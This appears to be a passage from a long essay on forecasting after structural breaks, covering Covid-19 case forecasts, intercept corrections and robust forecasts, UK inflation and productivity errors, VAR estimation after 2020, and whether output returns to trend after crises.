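People who die of Covid-19 have usually tested positive some time before, so forecasters can use recent cases to predict deaths. There was no similarly reliable early signal for cases. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated 9.7 million forecasts made for the Hub between July 2020 and December 2021, at horizons of one to four weeks. Only seven of 22 teams beat a forecast of "no change" for states and territories, while 11 did for the country as a whole. A Los Alamos model that extrapolates the growth rate was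 one of the few to beat "no change" at both scales, but it was less accurate than "no change" in smaller counties.

Lopez and colleagues also sorted the weeks into rises, peaks, falls and low points, and scored each model against the benchmark's average performance. Most models did better than this average at peaks and low points but worse during rises and falls, and rises were the hardest. Forecasts of a further increase were most common at peaks, just as the increase was ending. Only two models, both ensembles, beat the benchmark in every phase. One of them stopped submitting in June 2021, before the Delta and Omicron waves, so its record leaves out some of the hardest months.

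When cases began to rise rapidly in the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, fewer than half of the reported figures fell within the forecasts' 95% intervals. The CDC stopped publishing case forecasts in December 2021. In its last set, the reported figures fell outside the ensemble forecast's 95% interval in most places at every horizon.

*Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models*, another study of case forecasts, compared the models with two benchmarks. About two-thirds of the models failed to beat a forecast of no change, but only about one-third failed to beat a simple linear trend. So at least a third must have beaten the linear trend but lost to the no-change forecast, and in those comparisons extending the recent trend was less accurate than assuming cases would stay level. Extending a trend helps while a wave is building but overshoots when the wave turns.

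Forecasts also did better on deaths than on cases in Europe. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* fixed its scoring rules in advance, then evaluated forecasts from 13 teams from October to December 2020, as the second wave arrived. Several models beat the benchmark on deaths up to four weeks ahead, but on cases only at shorter horizons. The prediction intervals were again too narrow.

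Newer methods have looked promising in retrospective tests. In 2025, *Synthetic method of analogues for emerging infectious disease forecasting* reported that a method designed for diseases with almost no history was competitive at every stage of the epidemic, although its prediction intervals were fairly wide. In August 2026, *Leveraging synthetic and genetic data to improve epidemic forecasting* tested models trained without any Covid-19 data. At the peak of the first Omicron wave, the versions that relied on total case counts predicted a flat or slightly falling path. Keeping Covid-19 out of the training data removes one form of leakage, but the designers, unlike the Hub's teams, still knew how the pandemic had unfolded, so these results don't yet change the conclusions drawn from the Hub's forecasts.

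### Did epidemic forecasting fail?

Ioannidis and colleagues argued in June 2020 that Covid-19 forecasting had failed. A Massachusetts General Hospital model had projected that reopening Georgia could lead to more than 23,000 deaths within a month, but 896 people died. A US government projection put deaths at about 3,000 a day by 1 June, roughly four times the actual number. Ioannidis and colleagues blamed poor data, groupthink and the assumption that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, among other things. Ioannidis also admitted that he had made a bad forecast that April, when he predicted fewer than 40,000 US deaths that season.

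Ioannidis and colleagues picked these striking misses from news coverage as examples of failure, so the examples can't be used to estimate how often forecasts failed. One of the forecasts they picked turned out to be right. In June, Ashish Jha of Harvard predicted that US deaths would pass 200,000 in September. They objected that daily deaths had already dropped below the rate he assumed, but daily deaths rose again that summer, and the total passed 200,000 in September.

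They also had more systematic evidence. *A Case Study in Model Failure?* (2020), which all three helped write, tested four models of daily deaths in New York State and found that only 10.2% of predictions came within 10% of the true figure. That is a poor result, but without a naive benchmark it is hard to know how much better anyone could have done. A Columbia University statistics blog titled its discussion of the dispute *(Some) forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (2020), and the Hub's later results support limiting the claim to some forecasts.

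Defenders of the models reply that a frightening forecast can prevent the outcome it describes. *MATHEMATICAL MODELS FOR COVID-19 PANDEMIC* argues that dire predictions reduce infections by changing behaviour, and that the most alarming figures assumed that nobody would intervene. In the earlier example, cases that double every four days grow 128-fold in four weeks. If the forecast leads people to halve their contacts after one week, cases grow only about 2.5-fold, and the forecast is 50 times too high even though it was correct about what would have happened otherwise.

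Almost any forecast that turns out too high can be defended by saying that lockdowns changed the outcome. Ioannidis and colleagues called this defence a "slippery, defensive path", and worried that scientists would credit lockdowns with the whole gap between prediction and outcome. A conditional forecast can be tested fairly only if its conditions hold, and nobody can rerun March 2020 without the lockdowns. Governments also kept changing policy for reasons unrelated to the forecasts. Houdroge, Palmer and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Frequent and unpredictable changes in COVID-19 policies and restrictions* that such changes make forecasts less accurate.

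Some of the failures can't be explained by people heeding the forecasts. A forecast published today has almost no effect on how many people die of Covid-19 tomorrow, yet IHME's next-day forecasts missed too. IHME had also built social distancing into its projections from the start. And when people heed a forecast, it ends up too high, but the Hub's main error was that its forecasts were usually too low while deaths were rising.

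The essayist and risk analyst Nassim Taleb rejected the terms of the argument. Taleb (2020) held that forecasters would have been wrong to issue single-number predictions even if the numbers had proved correct. His reason is that the death tolls of pandemics have an extremely heavy tail, in which the chance of a toll above x falls off as

P(X > x) = K·x^(−α)

with α below 1. If α is 0.5, for example, a toll 100 times larger is only 10 times rarer, so the largest pandemics dominate the average however rare they are. In the pure formula, the average is infinite. The size of the world's population sets a limit in practice, but a past average is still almost useless as a guide. Even for a milder tail, with α near 1.13, Taleb calculates that an average needs 10^14 observations to be as reliable as one from 30 observations of a normal distribution. He concludes that governments should act early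 against the worst case, while doing so is cheap, and not wait for better data.

Ioannidis and colleagues reply that Taleb's estimate of the tail rests on the 72 best-known epidemics, which leaves out the many small outbreaks that nobody recorded. They accept strict measures early on, when little is known. But they object that "prepare for the worst" doesn't specify how unlikely an outcome to prepare for or how much to sacrifice, and they compare a long lockdown to fire insurance that costs more than the house. They agree with Taleb that a single number summarizes a skewed risk poorly, and want forecasters to publish the whole range of outcomes with probabilities.

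Taleb's argument is strongest for decisions made at the start of an outbreak, when the outbreak might fade away or kill millions. It is much weaker against the Hub's forecasts, which covered the next four weeks of an epidemic already under way and gave full ranges of possible outcomes. A hospital deciding how many nurses it will need next month can't plan for the worst pandemic in history every time. For deaths, at least, the ensemble was a better guide than assuming nothing would change.

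## Can a trend forecast be repaired once the break has happened?

Forecasters usually miss the start of a rupture, so it matters a lot how soon they correct their forecasts afterwards. Some repeat the same mistake for years. The econometricians Michael Clements, David Hendry and Jennifer Castle offer an explanation and some simple repairs. The repairs work well when a shock has lasting effects, but can make the next forecast worse when it doesn't.

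### Why the errors keep the same sign

Every economic model leaves things out, and it is natural to blame bad forecasts on that. Clements, Hendry and Castle argue that an incomplete model is rarely enough to cause forecast failure, by which they mean forecasts much less accurate than the model's past fit would suggest. Suppose a variable follows

y = θ + β₁·(x₁ − mean of x₁) + β₂·(x₂ − mean of x₂) + noise

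where θ is the long-run mean of y. A forecaster who has never heard of x₂ leaves it out. The model then fits less well, but the deviations of x₂ from its mean average out to zero, so the forecasts are still right on average. The future errors are also about as large as the forecaster expects, because x₂ was already missing from the model when it was fitted to past data.

If θ drops from 100 to 90, forecasts will be 10 too high on average until the forecaster changes the estimate of θ, even if the equation was exactly right before the drop. If β₁ and β₂ change but θ stays at 100, the errors get larger but remain centred on zero. Persistent failure therefore comes mainly from shifts in a series' mean or, if the series is growing, in its trend.

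Many economic models also pull their forecasts back towards a long-run value. If a model closes half the gap to that value each period, and the value is still set at 100 after the series has settled at 90, it forecasts 95 for the next period, then 97.5, then 98.75. The series stays at 90, so the forecaster starts again from there and predicts the same recovery. Every forecast is too high, and at long horizons the error approaches 10.

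### Three repairs and what they cost

A simpler series equals 100 plus random noise with a standard deviation of 2, unrelated from one period to the next. The best forecast is 100, which has an error variance of 4. The "last value" forecast, another name for "no change", has an error variance of 8, because it adds the noise in the latest figure to the noise in the next one. An average of the last four values has an error variance between the two.

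The table shows what happens if the series suddenly drops to 90. The last two columns leave out the noise and give the size of the forecast error in each of the first five periods.

| Forecast | RMSE in calm times | Misses if the drop is permanent | Misses if the drop lasts one period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old mean | 2.0 | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 10, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Last value | 2.8 | 10, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 10, 10, 0, 0, 0 |
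| Average of last four values | 2.2 | 10, 7.5, 5, 2.5, 0 | 10, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 |

The "last value" forecast adds a small squared error in every calm period but reduces the error after a large, lasting drop. If the drop is permanent and a forecaster who relies on the old mean takes ten periods to abandon it, using the last value over that time would save enough squared error to offset the extra error from about 215 calm periods. The saving depends on the size of the drop. If the series fell by only 2, the standard deviation of the noise, the old mean would do just as well as the last value even after the drop.

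A forecaster with a more elaborate model doesn't have to throw it away to get this protection. An intercept correction adds the model's latest error to its next forecast. If f is the model's forecast and y the actual figure, the corrected forecast is

f(T + 1) + [y(T) − f(T)]

The same expression can be rearranged as

y(T) + [f(T + 1) − f(T)]

which starts from the latest figure and adds the change that the model predicts. This second form is called differencing. An outdated long-run mean raises f(T + 1) and f(T) equally, so it cancels out, while whatever the model has learned about other variables remains. In the earlier example, where the model kept forecasting a recovery to 95, the corrected forecast is 90. Smoothed versions replace the latest figure with an average over recent periods, which makes them less sensitive to noise but slower to adjust.

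Forecasters used intercept corrections for decades before anyone explained why they helped. Some economists in the 1960s called them "con adjustments", according to *A Novel Approach to Forecasting After Large Forecast Errors* (Castle, Doornik and Hendry, 2026). Hendry once criticised a Federal Reserve economist for using them, asking why anyone would adjust a good model, but changed his mind after advising a parliamentary committee on forecasting in 1991.

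All these repairs depend on the latest figures, which statistical agencies may later revise. A single unusually low figure could be a real drop, which the forecaster should carry forward, or a measurement error, which the forecaster should ignore.

### Britain after 2008

Clements, Hendry and Castle tried the repairs on UK output growth. They fitted several models to data from 1958 to 2007, then forecast each of the next 14 quarters one quarter ahead. The models that had fitted the past best made large errors in the recession. One of the worst was a vector autoregression (VAR), which predicts several series from recent values of all of them. A differenced version of the same VAR, with the same estimated coefficients, was among the best. The robust forecasts avoided significant failure, but their prediction intervals were much wider. The test used figures published in 2011, which showed the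 2008 downturn more clearly than the figures available at the time.

Forecasts of UK unemployment didn't need repair after the 2008 crisis. Models fitted to data from 1865 to 2008 forecast unemployment well from 2009 to 2014, and in 2010 the corrections made the forecasts worse. Output fell by about 6% in 2008–09, yet unemployment rose only from 5.5% to 8%. In the early 1990s, it rose from 7% to 10% after output fell by 2%. Robust forecasts did better in 1944–49 and 1975–80, when unemployment did shift. Knowing the exact depth of the recession would not have been enough for a forecaster in 2008 to tell which of the two series would need correcting.

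Since 2010, productivity forecasts from the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which produces the UK government's official forecasts, have stayed well above actual output per hour worked, as if growth were about to return to its rate before the financial crisis. In effect, the OBR treated a slope change as a level shift and expected the old growth rate to resume from a lower starting point.

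Castle, Hendry and Martinez (2026), in *Improving Forecasting Accuracy at the OBR*, used real-time data to compare these forecasts, at horizons of up to five years, with a "smooth random walk", a robust forecast that replaces the fixed long-run value with an average over the previous two years. For 2010 to early 2020, the robust forecast was substantially more accurate from about five quarters ahead. When they extended the test to 2025, the two were about equally accurate up to roughly ten quarters ahead, and beyond that the robust forecast's advantage over the OBR's grew with the horizon.

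Errors from a missed slope change grow over time, so they show up mostly at long horizons. Those horizons also matter most to the government, because the Chancellor uses forecasts three to five years ahead to judge how much the government can spend or cut from taxes without breaking the fiscal rules.

In *Why does the OBR keep making large forecasting errors?* (2026), the same three economists blame the OBR's main model, which the Treasury built in the 1970s and which keeps returning to an old trend unless someone updates it. The model can't be the whole explanation, because the OBR's staff also adjust its output by judgement. They could have removed the predicted recovery, so presumably they believed in it too.

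A weakness of the comparison is that Castle, Hendry and Martinez helped to design the method they were testing and published it in 2022, when they already knew how poor productivity growth had been since 2008. They report a similar pattern since late 2022, but that is only 13 quarters, so it includes very few long-horizon forecasts with known outcomes.

### A new trend from one or two observations

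UK inflation rose from mid-2021 and was above 9% in late 2022, as the economy reopened after lockdowns, supply chains broke down and Russia invaded Ukraine. The Bank of England made large forecast errors. In a paper on such errors, Castle and colleagues asked how soon a forecaster could have recovered by estimating a new trend almost immediately.

They began with the logarithm of the monthly price index and a trend line fitted to data from January 2010 to March 2021. In April 2021, prices were 0.7% above the line. That might have been an outlier, in which case the best forecast for May was the old line. It might have been a level shift, in which case the whole line should move up by 0.7%, or a slope change, in which case the gap would keep growing. They set the April figure aside, kept the old line and waited a month. When May's figure was also far above the line, they tested whether a new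 trend could account for both misses. The trend they chose had the form

y(t) = a + δ·t + ψ·ln s(t) + noise

where δ is the old slope and s(t) equals 1 until March, 2 in April, 3 in May and so on. Before the break ln s(t) is zero, so the new term has no effect. Afterwards it bends the line upwards, steeply at first and then less so.

A single month is enough to estimate ψ. April's forecast error of 0.7% should equal ψ·ln 2, which makes ψ about 1%. With that value, the forecast for prices is 1.1% above the old trend line in May and 1.9% above it in September. The forecasts up to September had an RMSE of 0.15%, slightly lower than the model's error on past data.

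Prices broke away from the new trend in October 2021 and broke again in April 2022 and October 2023. Castle and colleagues repeated the procedure each time. The trend they estimated in spring 2022 lasted longest. Its forecasts, up to 16 months ahead, had an RMSE of 0.47% for the price level and captured the peak in annual inflation and its first eight monthly falls. An earlier version, *Forecasting UK Inflation over 2021–2024* (Castle, Doornik and Hendry, 2025), counted only seven large errors across the three years, though the model would have failed for long stretches without the corrections.

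Nobody made these forecasts at the time, however, and they depended heavily on the shape of the new trend. The 2022 trend was logarithmic, so it flattened over time and implied falling inflation. A straight line through the same two months would have implied continued high inflation, and two observations are hardly enough to tell a straight line from a curve. Castle and colleagues also concede that part of the predicted fall was an artefact of comparing prices with those of a year earlier, which had already risen sharply. Their forecasts for April to August 2024 were a cleaner test, because the data became available only after they had finished the original analysis. Those forecasts were mostly too low, with an RMSE of 0.43%.

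They also ran simulations to test how quickly the method detects a change in growth. If the change was at least four times the standard deviation of the noise, the method detected it in the first month in more than 90% of runs. Changes half that size took two months to detect. If growth had not changed, adding a new trend made the forecasts slightly worse, and some of that loss of accuracy remained after four observations. They warn that the forecasts can suffer more if the first miss was really an outlier or a level shift, so they usually waited for a second miss.

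### What to do with the figures for 2020

In April 2020, the US unemployment rate rose by about ten percentage points, roughly a hundred times its usual monthly change. Standard estimation methods square the errors, so a month like that can outweigh decades of ordinary data. Forecasters had to decide whether such figures should change their estimates of how the economy works. They also had to decide how uncertain the following months would be.

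The simplest approach was to leave the worst months out of the estimation data. Schorfheide and Song (2021), in *Real-Time Forecasting with a (Standard) Mixed-Frequency VAR During a Pandemic*, did this with a VAR of eleven US series and published new forecasts every month from April 2020 to August 2021. They estimated the VAR from data up to January 2020 but started each forecast from the latest figures. This assumes that the pandemic was an enormous shock that did not change how the economy normally works.

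At the end of April 2020, the model forecast that output would fall by 2.8% in the second quarter, but it fell by 9.4%. A month later, when the model had April's figures to start from, its forecasts implied that output would stay 15% to 20% below its December 2019 level until the end of 2021, with unemployment above 13%. In fact, output returned to that level by the end of 2021 and unemployment dropped below 6%. The forecasts were too low because past shocks to the US economy had faded slowly, so the estimated relationships projected that the lockdown's effects would last for years. When the spring data were included in the estimation, the central forecast of output for late 2020 fell further, to more than 40% below that level.

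Schorfheide and Song recommend leaving out March to June 2020 when estimating a vector autoregression (VAR) and keeping everything after that. From July 2020, the resulting forecasts were about as accurate as those of the Survey of Professional Forecasters, and more accurate for output, but they missed the rise in inflation in 2021.

In *How to estimate a VAR after March 2020*, Lenza and Primiceri (2020) kept all the data but allowed for a temporary jump in volatility. They multiplied the model's random shocks by a factor s, which was 1 before the pandemic. They estimated s at about 17 for March 2020, 70 for April and 20 for May. A month's weight in the estimation is proportional to 1/s², so April counted about 1/4,900 as much as a normal month. The estimated relationships were therefore very similar to those estimated without these three months.

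The forecast ranges were very different. Lenza and Primiceri had no data after May, so they assumed that the excess volatility would shrink by 20% a month, which would still leave shocks in May 2021 more than twice their normal size. They concluded that dropping the pandemic data "vastly underestimates uncertainty". The published version, *How to estimate a vector autoregression after March 2020* (Lenza and Primiceri, 2022), says only that it "may" do so. Schorfheide and Song tried the method with later data. Its central forecasts were close to their own, but its ranges were unreasonably wide in hindsight because the estimated volatility faded too slowly.

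Andrea Carriero, Todd Clark, Massimiliano Marcellino and Elmar Mertens started from models in which volatility changes over time. In these models a burst of volatility usually persists, so two or three extreme months would imply wild swings for years. They added occasional outliers that don't affect later volatility, and gave the ordinary shocks heavier tails. Their method treats the pandemic as a few outlier months that could recur at any time, whereas Lenza and Primiceri treat it as a single turbulent period that fades.

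None of these methods allows for a sudden change in the economy's long-run growth rate, so all three would have failed if that rate had changed in 2020. The months they downweight may also contain some useful information. In *Pandemic Priors*, Cascaldi-Garcia used the data to help choose how much weight to give the pandemic months, and found that it was best to ignore most, but not all, of the information in them.

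Another approach is to use machine learning to let the relationships between variables change with economic conditions. *Can Machine Learning Catch the COVID-19 Recession?* (Goulet Coulombe, Marcellino and Stevanović, 2021) tested a range of methods on UK data, with forecasts one to three months ahead from 2008 to late 2020. One of them, the random forest, sorts past months into groups with similar conditions and averages what happened next. It can't forecast a record fall, because an average of past outcomes is never lower than the lowest of them. A variant, the macroeconomic random forest, fits a small linear equation within each group, so it can forecast values outside the past range.

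This made a big difference for hours worked, which fell further in 2020 than ever before. One month ahead, the mean squared error of the macroeconomic forests was 22% to 31% lower than that of a simple autoregression, which forecasts a series from its own recent values. Every other method did worse than the autoregression. But government support kept employment fairly stable, and the best method for forecasting it two and three months ahead was a random forest whose inputs included moving averages of past data. It clearly beat the ordinary random forest.

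Forecasts of house prices failed for a different reason. The training data began in 1998 and contained only one recession, in 2008–09, when output and house prices fell together. When activity collapsed in 2020, many of the models therefore predicted a slump in house prices that never came. Linear models with many predictors had squared errors more than ten times the autoregression's. The only methods that beat the autoregression were macroeconomic forests whose equations used only past values of the house price series.

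Goulet Coulombe and colleagues identified the best methods for 2020 after seeing the results, and a forecaster who chose a method by its past performance would have done badly. The method that forecast employment best before the pandemic then predicted a catastrophic fall that didn't happen. The neural network that had been best at forecasting hours worked also failed in 2020.

### Forecasting the break itself

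All these repairs begin after at least one bad forecast. To avoid that first miss, a forecaster would have to predict the break itself. *Forecasting breaks and forecasting during breaks* (Castle, Fawcett and Hendry, 2011) lists six conditions for doing so. The break must be predictable in principle, relevant information must exist, and that information must be available when the forecast is made. The forecaster also needs a model that uses the information and a way of choosing that model in advance. Finally, the resulting forecasts must be accurate enough to be useful.

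Castle, Fawcett and Hendry's main example is the Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004. No one had the information to predict the earthquake that caused it. Once the earthquake had happened, sensors could have given distant coasts some warning, but at the time only the Pacific had them. In the financial crisis, some of the causes were visible beforehand, such as risky mortgage lending and high levels of debt. Others became known only later, including huge loans that banks had kept off their balance sheets, and others depended on decisions that could have gone either way, such as letting the investment bank Lehman Brothers fail. Castle, Fawcett and Hendry thought it was worth trying to forecast breaks, but they had no clear-cut example of anyone forecasting an economic one.

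## Do economies return to their old trend after a crisis?

Intercept corrections and other repairs improve forecasts only when a shock lasts. Economists have argued since the early 1980s about whether shocks to national output usually last. The answer determines whether a forecaster should keep extending the old trend line after a crisis.

### Two statistical pictures

In the first picture, output has a fixed trend line and shocks push it off the line for a while:

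ln y(t) = a + b·t + u(t), where u(t) = ρ·u(t − 1) + e(t)

Here e(t) is this year's shock and ρ, a number between 0 and 1, is the share of last year's deviation that remains. Economists call such a series trend-stationary. If ρ is 0.7 and a crisis pushes output 5% below the line, output is 0.8% below after five years and 0.1% below after ten.

In the second picture there is no line to return to. Output grows by b, plus or minus a shock, from wherever it happens to be:

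ln y(t) = ln y(t − 1) + b + e(t)

A 5% loss is then still a 5% loss a century later. Such a series is said to have a unit root, because the first equation turns into the second when ρ equals one. The best long-range forecast is the old trend line for a trend-stationary series, and a random walk with drift, starting from the latest figure, for a series with a unit root.

The two are hard to tell apart in practice. If ρ is 0.95, half of a deviation remains after 13 or 14 years, and several decades of data may look much as they would with a unit root.

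Charles Nelson and Charles Plosser started the modern debate with *Trends and Random Walks in Macroeconomic Time Series* (1982). They tested 14 long US series, including output, wages and share prices, and could not reject a unit root in any except unemployment. Failing to reject a unit root doesn't prove one exists, but many economists came to doubt that output had a fixed trend.

Pierre Perron replied in *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis* (1989). He showed that the standard test tends to find a unit root in a series that fluctuates around a trend line with one break, even though every shock except the break fades. When he allowed for a drop in the long series at the crash of 1929 and a change in the slope of post-war output at the oil shock of 1973, he could reject a unit root for most of the series.

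Perron knew the history when he picked the break dates, which is a form of leakage. Eric Zivot and Donald Andrews later estimated the break date from the data instead and found weaker evidence against a unit root. If Perron was right, nearly all shocks to output fade, and one or two in a lifetime don't. This describes the past neatly, but it doesn't much help someone in the middle of a crisis decide whether that crisis is one of the exceptions.

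### What usually follows a crisis

The evidence leans towards lasting losses after crises. In *Growth Dynamics*, Cerra and Saxena (2008) studied a large set of rich and poor countries. They estimated how a country's growth depends on its recent growth and on whether a crisis struck, then added up the growth effects year by year to get the effect on the level of output. To return to its old trend, an economy must grow faster than normal for a time after the crisis. They found a partial rebound after civil wars, but no significant one after financial crises.

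In *The Economic Scars of Crises and Recessions* (2018), the same economists recall that their sample of 190 countries showed a persistent loss of about 5% of output after a balance-of-payments crisis, in which a country runs short of foreign currency. The loss was about 10% after a banking crisis and 15% when the two occurred together. With data up to 2012, they extended the claim to all types of recession and advised forecasters to predict growth more conservatively after a recession.

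Reinhart and Rogoff (2014), in *Recovery from Financial Crises*, studied income per person around 100 banking crises. Countries took an average of about eight years to regain their pre-crisis income. Regaining that level can still leave a country well below its old trend. If its income had been growing at 2% a year, it would be about 15% below its earlier path after eight years without net growth.

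These are averages, and individual cases differ a lot. Sweden after 1991 and South Korea after 1997 regained their old growth rates but never made up the lost output (a level shift). Growth in Japan and Thailand stayed slower (a slope change). Turkey eventually returned to its old path after its 2000 crisis, and Mexico rose above its old path after 1994. Some of the variation has identifiable causes, as the IMF reported in October 2018 that countries with larger financial vulnerabilities before the 2008 crisis lost more output after it. Still, a forecaster would have been badly wrong to apply the average loss to Mexico in 1995 or to expect Japan to recover like Turkey.

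### The United States after 2008

US forecasters at first expected a rebound. The Council on Foreign Relations note *Is the U.S. Output Gap Overstated?* describes a Congressional Budget Office forecast that output would grow by 4.4% in 2014 and 5.0% in 2015, fast enough to return the economy to its pre-crisis path. A similar rebound had happened before, when strong growth in 1983 and 1984 quickly closed the gap left by the recessions of the early 1980s. But according to the note, industrial capacity had kept expanding during those recessions, whereas after 2008 both capacity and the labour force had shrunk. Actual growth in 2014 and 2015 fell far short of the forecast.

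CBO (2012) calculated that output grew nearly nine percentage points less in the three years after the recession than in the average post-war recovery. It attributed about two-thirds of the difference to slower growth in potential output, which is the most an economy can produce for long without pushing up inflation.

CBO then kept lowering its estimates of potential output. At first, it expected the recession to reduce potential output by about 2% on average between 2017 and 2021. By February 2014, its projection for 2017 was 7.3% lower than in January 2007, according to a CBO review quoted in beSpacific's *Revisions to CBO's Projection of Potential Output Since 2007*. Brookings' *The Bad News in the CBO Report* put the total cut at about 9% after a further revision.

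The 2% and the 9% don't measure quite the same thing, because about half of the larger figure came from trends that had begun before the recession. CBO's later estimates, in *Supplemental Material for An Update to the Economic Outlook* (2020), give an idea of those trends. Potential output grew by 2.6% a year from 2002 to 2007 and by 1.6% a year from 2008 to 2019. Growth in the potential labour force dropped from 1.0% to 0.5%, and growth in output per worker from 1.6% to 1.1%. Much of the drop in labour force growth came from an ageing population, which demographers could foresee. A 2007 forecast that extended the old trend would therefore have been too high by 2019 even without the financial crisis, so the crisis doesn't account for the whole gap.

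Coibion, Gorodnichenko and Ulate (2018) argue in *The Cyclical Sensitivity in Estimates of Potential Output* that falling estimates of potential output do not prove that the loss was permanent. They collected estimates as published at the time by CBO, the Federal Reserve, the IMF and others, and examined how these moved after different kinds of shock. Changes in interest rates or government spending affect output only temporarily, so they should not change potential output, but the estimates gradually moved in the same direction as output. Changes in productivity have a lasting effect, but the estimates took years to catch up. A simple smoothing formula applied to past output gave nearly identical results.

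If official estimates of potential output behave like a moving average, they will fall after any long slump. Successive cuts then reflect years of low output and are very little evidence of whether it will stay low. Coibion and colleagues used other methods, designed to separate lasting shocks from temporary ones. Their results suggested that actual output dropped 5 to 10 percentage points further below potential between early 2007 and early 2017, leaving the US economy a good deal of room to catch up.

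Cerra and Saxena also distrust the official estimates, but for nearly the opposite reason. They think the output was lost immediately and for good, and that forecasters kept hoping for a recovery because the estimates were revised slowly. By a rough calculation, if potential output had kept growing after 2007 at its average rate since 1982, it would have been about 16% higher in 2017 than CBO's later figures imply. That gap is larger than the highest estimate of how much output could still recover. Coibion and colleagues may well have been right that part of the loss was recoverable, but output could not have returned to its old trend.

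### The United States after 2020

CBO's last forecast before the pandemic, *The Economic Outlook for 2020 to 2030 in 24 slides* (January 2020), projected that output would grow by 2.2% in 2020 and by an average of 1.7% a year from 2021 to 2030. It gave a two-thirds chance that growth would average between 0.5% and 3.1% over five years.

Equibles' *Real Gross Domestic Product (GDPC1)* gives official output figures through the third quarter of 2026. In November, BEA raised its estimate of growth in that quarter from an annual rate of 3.4% to 4.3%, as The Standard's *US third-quarter GDP growth revised sharply higher* (2026) reported. We can work out the level of output at the end of 2019 from the 1.2% fall in the following quarter, given in CRFB's *CBO Releases Interim Economic Projections* (2020), though later revisions may have changed that figure slightly.

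On these numbers, real output was 10% below CBO's January projection in the second quarter of 2020. It caught up in late 2021, was almost exactly on the projected path in mid-2022, and was about 5% above it by the third quarter of 2026. Growth over the first five years averaged 2.4%, well within CBO's range. The forecast missed the rupture but was a good guide to output afterward.

The later gap may have little to do with the pandemic. Investment in artificial intelligence contributed a lot to growth in 2026, and business spending on equipment rose at an annual rate of 21.8% in the third quarter. Waiting longer to judge a trend allows more unrelated events to affect the result.

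All of these figures are in real terms, meaning after inflation. The results are different for nominal output, which is measured in current dollars. The first three nominal figures in the table come from the Economic Policy Institute's comparison, *Nominal GDP (Demand, kind of) and Potential Output (Supply, kind of)*. The last combines CBO's projected growth rates, the projected level for early 2020 implied by Swagel (2020) in *Comparison of CBO's May 2020 Interim Projections of Gross Domestic Product*, and the actual level at the end of 2025 from Ball State University's *Gross Domestic Product*.

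| Quarter | Real output against CBO's January 2020 projection | Nominal output against the same projection |
|---|---|---|
| 2020, second | 10% below | 12% below |
| 2021, fourth | 1% above | 2% above |
| 2022, second | on the line | 3% above |
| 2025, fourth | 4% above | about 15% above |

Most of the 15% is inflation that CBO did not foresee. Someone who tested the forecast on nominal figures would conclude that the economy was far from its old path, when much of the change was in the price level. Nominal and real figures can diverge quickly. For the second quarter of 2026, BEA (2026) initially estimated nominal growth at an annual rate of 7.9% and real growth at 1.5%.

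US output held to its pre-pandemic projection, but British output fell short. In March 2020 the OBR, whose productivity forecasts had been too high for a decade, published a forecast that took no account of the virus and had output growing by about 7% between 2019 and 2024. It actually grew by roughly 4%. Britain was also hit hard by the rise in gas prices in 2022, so the shortfall can't all be blamed on Covid-19.

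### The long view, and where to start the line

The most famous return to an old trend, that of US income per person after the Great Depression, took much longer. In *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models* (1995), the Stanford economist Charles Jones imagined an economist in 1929 who fits a straight line to the logarithm of US income per person since 1880 and extends it to 1987. The line came close to actual income per person in 1987, despite the Depression and a world war.

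The same trend line would have been far too high for most of the 1930s. Output fell by about a quarter between 1929 and 1933, and income per person was still well below the old path when war broke out in Europe. In a backtest that ended in 1939, the Depression would have looked like a lasting break.

Perron did count the Depression as a permanent drop, since his trend for the long series falls in 1929 and stays down. His series measures real output for the whole economy and starts in 1909, while Jones used income per person and started about thirty years earlier. Whether the Depression left a permanent mark depends partly on which years the analyst uses to fit the trend.

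The same is true of the more recent ruptures. The next table uses CBO's July 2020 estimates of potential output to calculate average growth from several starting years to 2007 and to 2019. It then extends a line at each rate from the last level before the rupture. It compares the 2007 lines with potential output in 2019, and the 2019 lines with actual output in the third quarter of 2026.

| Start of the data | Trend growth up to 2007 | Outcome in 2019 | Trend growth up to 2019 | Outcome in late 2026 |
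|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 3.5% | 20% below | 3.2% | 5% below |
| 1982 | 3.1% | 16% below | 2.6% | 1% below |
| 1991 | 3.0% | 15% below | 2.4% | on the line |
| 2002 | 2.6% | 11% below | 1.9% | 3% above |
| 2008 | – | – | 1.6% | 6% above |

For 2008, every line was far too high, though the size of the error depends on the starting year. If anything, the table understates the error, because it uses figures that CBO had already revised down. According to CEPR's *CBO Keeps Revising Down Potential GDP*, CBO estimated in 2005 that the potential output of private businesses outside farming would grow by 3.43% a year between 2000 and 2015. Ten years later, its estimate for the same period was 2.45%. A forecaster working in real time would probably have drawn a steeper line than any that starts in 1982 or later.

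Whether US output recovered fully after 2020 depends on the year in which the trend starts, because output fell short of the trend in the full post-war data but beat the trend since 2008. CBO's projection of 1.7% was close to the post-2008 trend, because CBO had spent the previous decade lowering its estimate. The "old trend" to which output returned in 2022 was therefore quite new. In late 2026 output was still about a fifth below the 1982–2007 trend, and the gap had widened since 2019 because output grew by 2.4% a year, compared with 3.1% for the trend.

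In July 2020, CBO lowered its projections for the whole decade and expected output to regain its pre-pandemic level only by the middle of 2022. Output did so in early 2021. By the end of 2022 it was about 5% above the July forecast and only 0.5% above the January one, so the forecast CBO made before allowing for the pandemic was much more accurate for that date. The July error was partly excusable, because CBO had assumed that Congress would provide no significant further aid, and Congress provided a great deal. After 2008, CBO had made the opposite mistake and expected output to return to its old path, which it never did. Extending the pre-crisis trend failed after the 2008 crisis but worked well for several years after the pandemic began, and a forecaster could not have known from past output alone which would happen in either case.

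## Can one crisis be used to forecast the next?

If a series' past can't show whether a loss will last, other crises may help. A historical analogue is a past episode that a forecaster uses as a guide to the present because the two seem alike. For the pandemic recession, some economists used the 2008 financial crisis, and others used the 1918 influenza to estimate the worst that could happen. When prices began to rise in 2021, the 1970s became another possible analogue. We can now check the numbers that all these comparisons produced.

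### Turning a resemblance into a number

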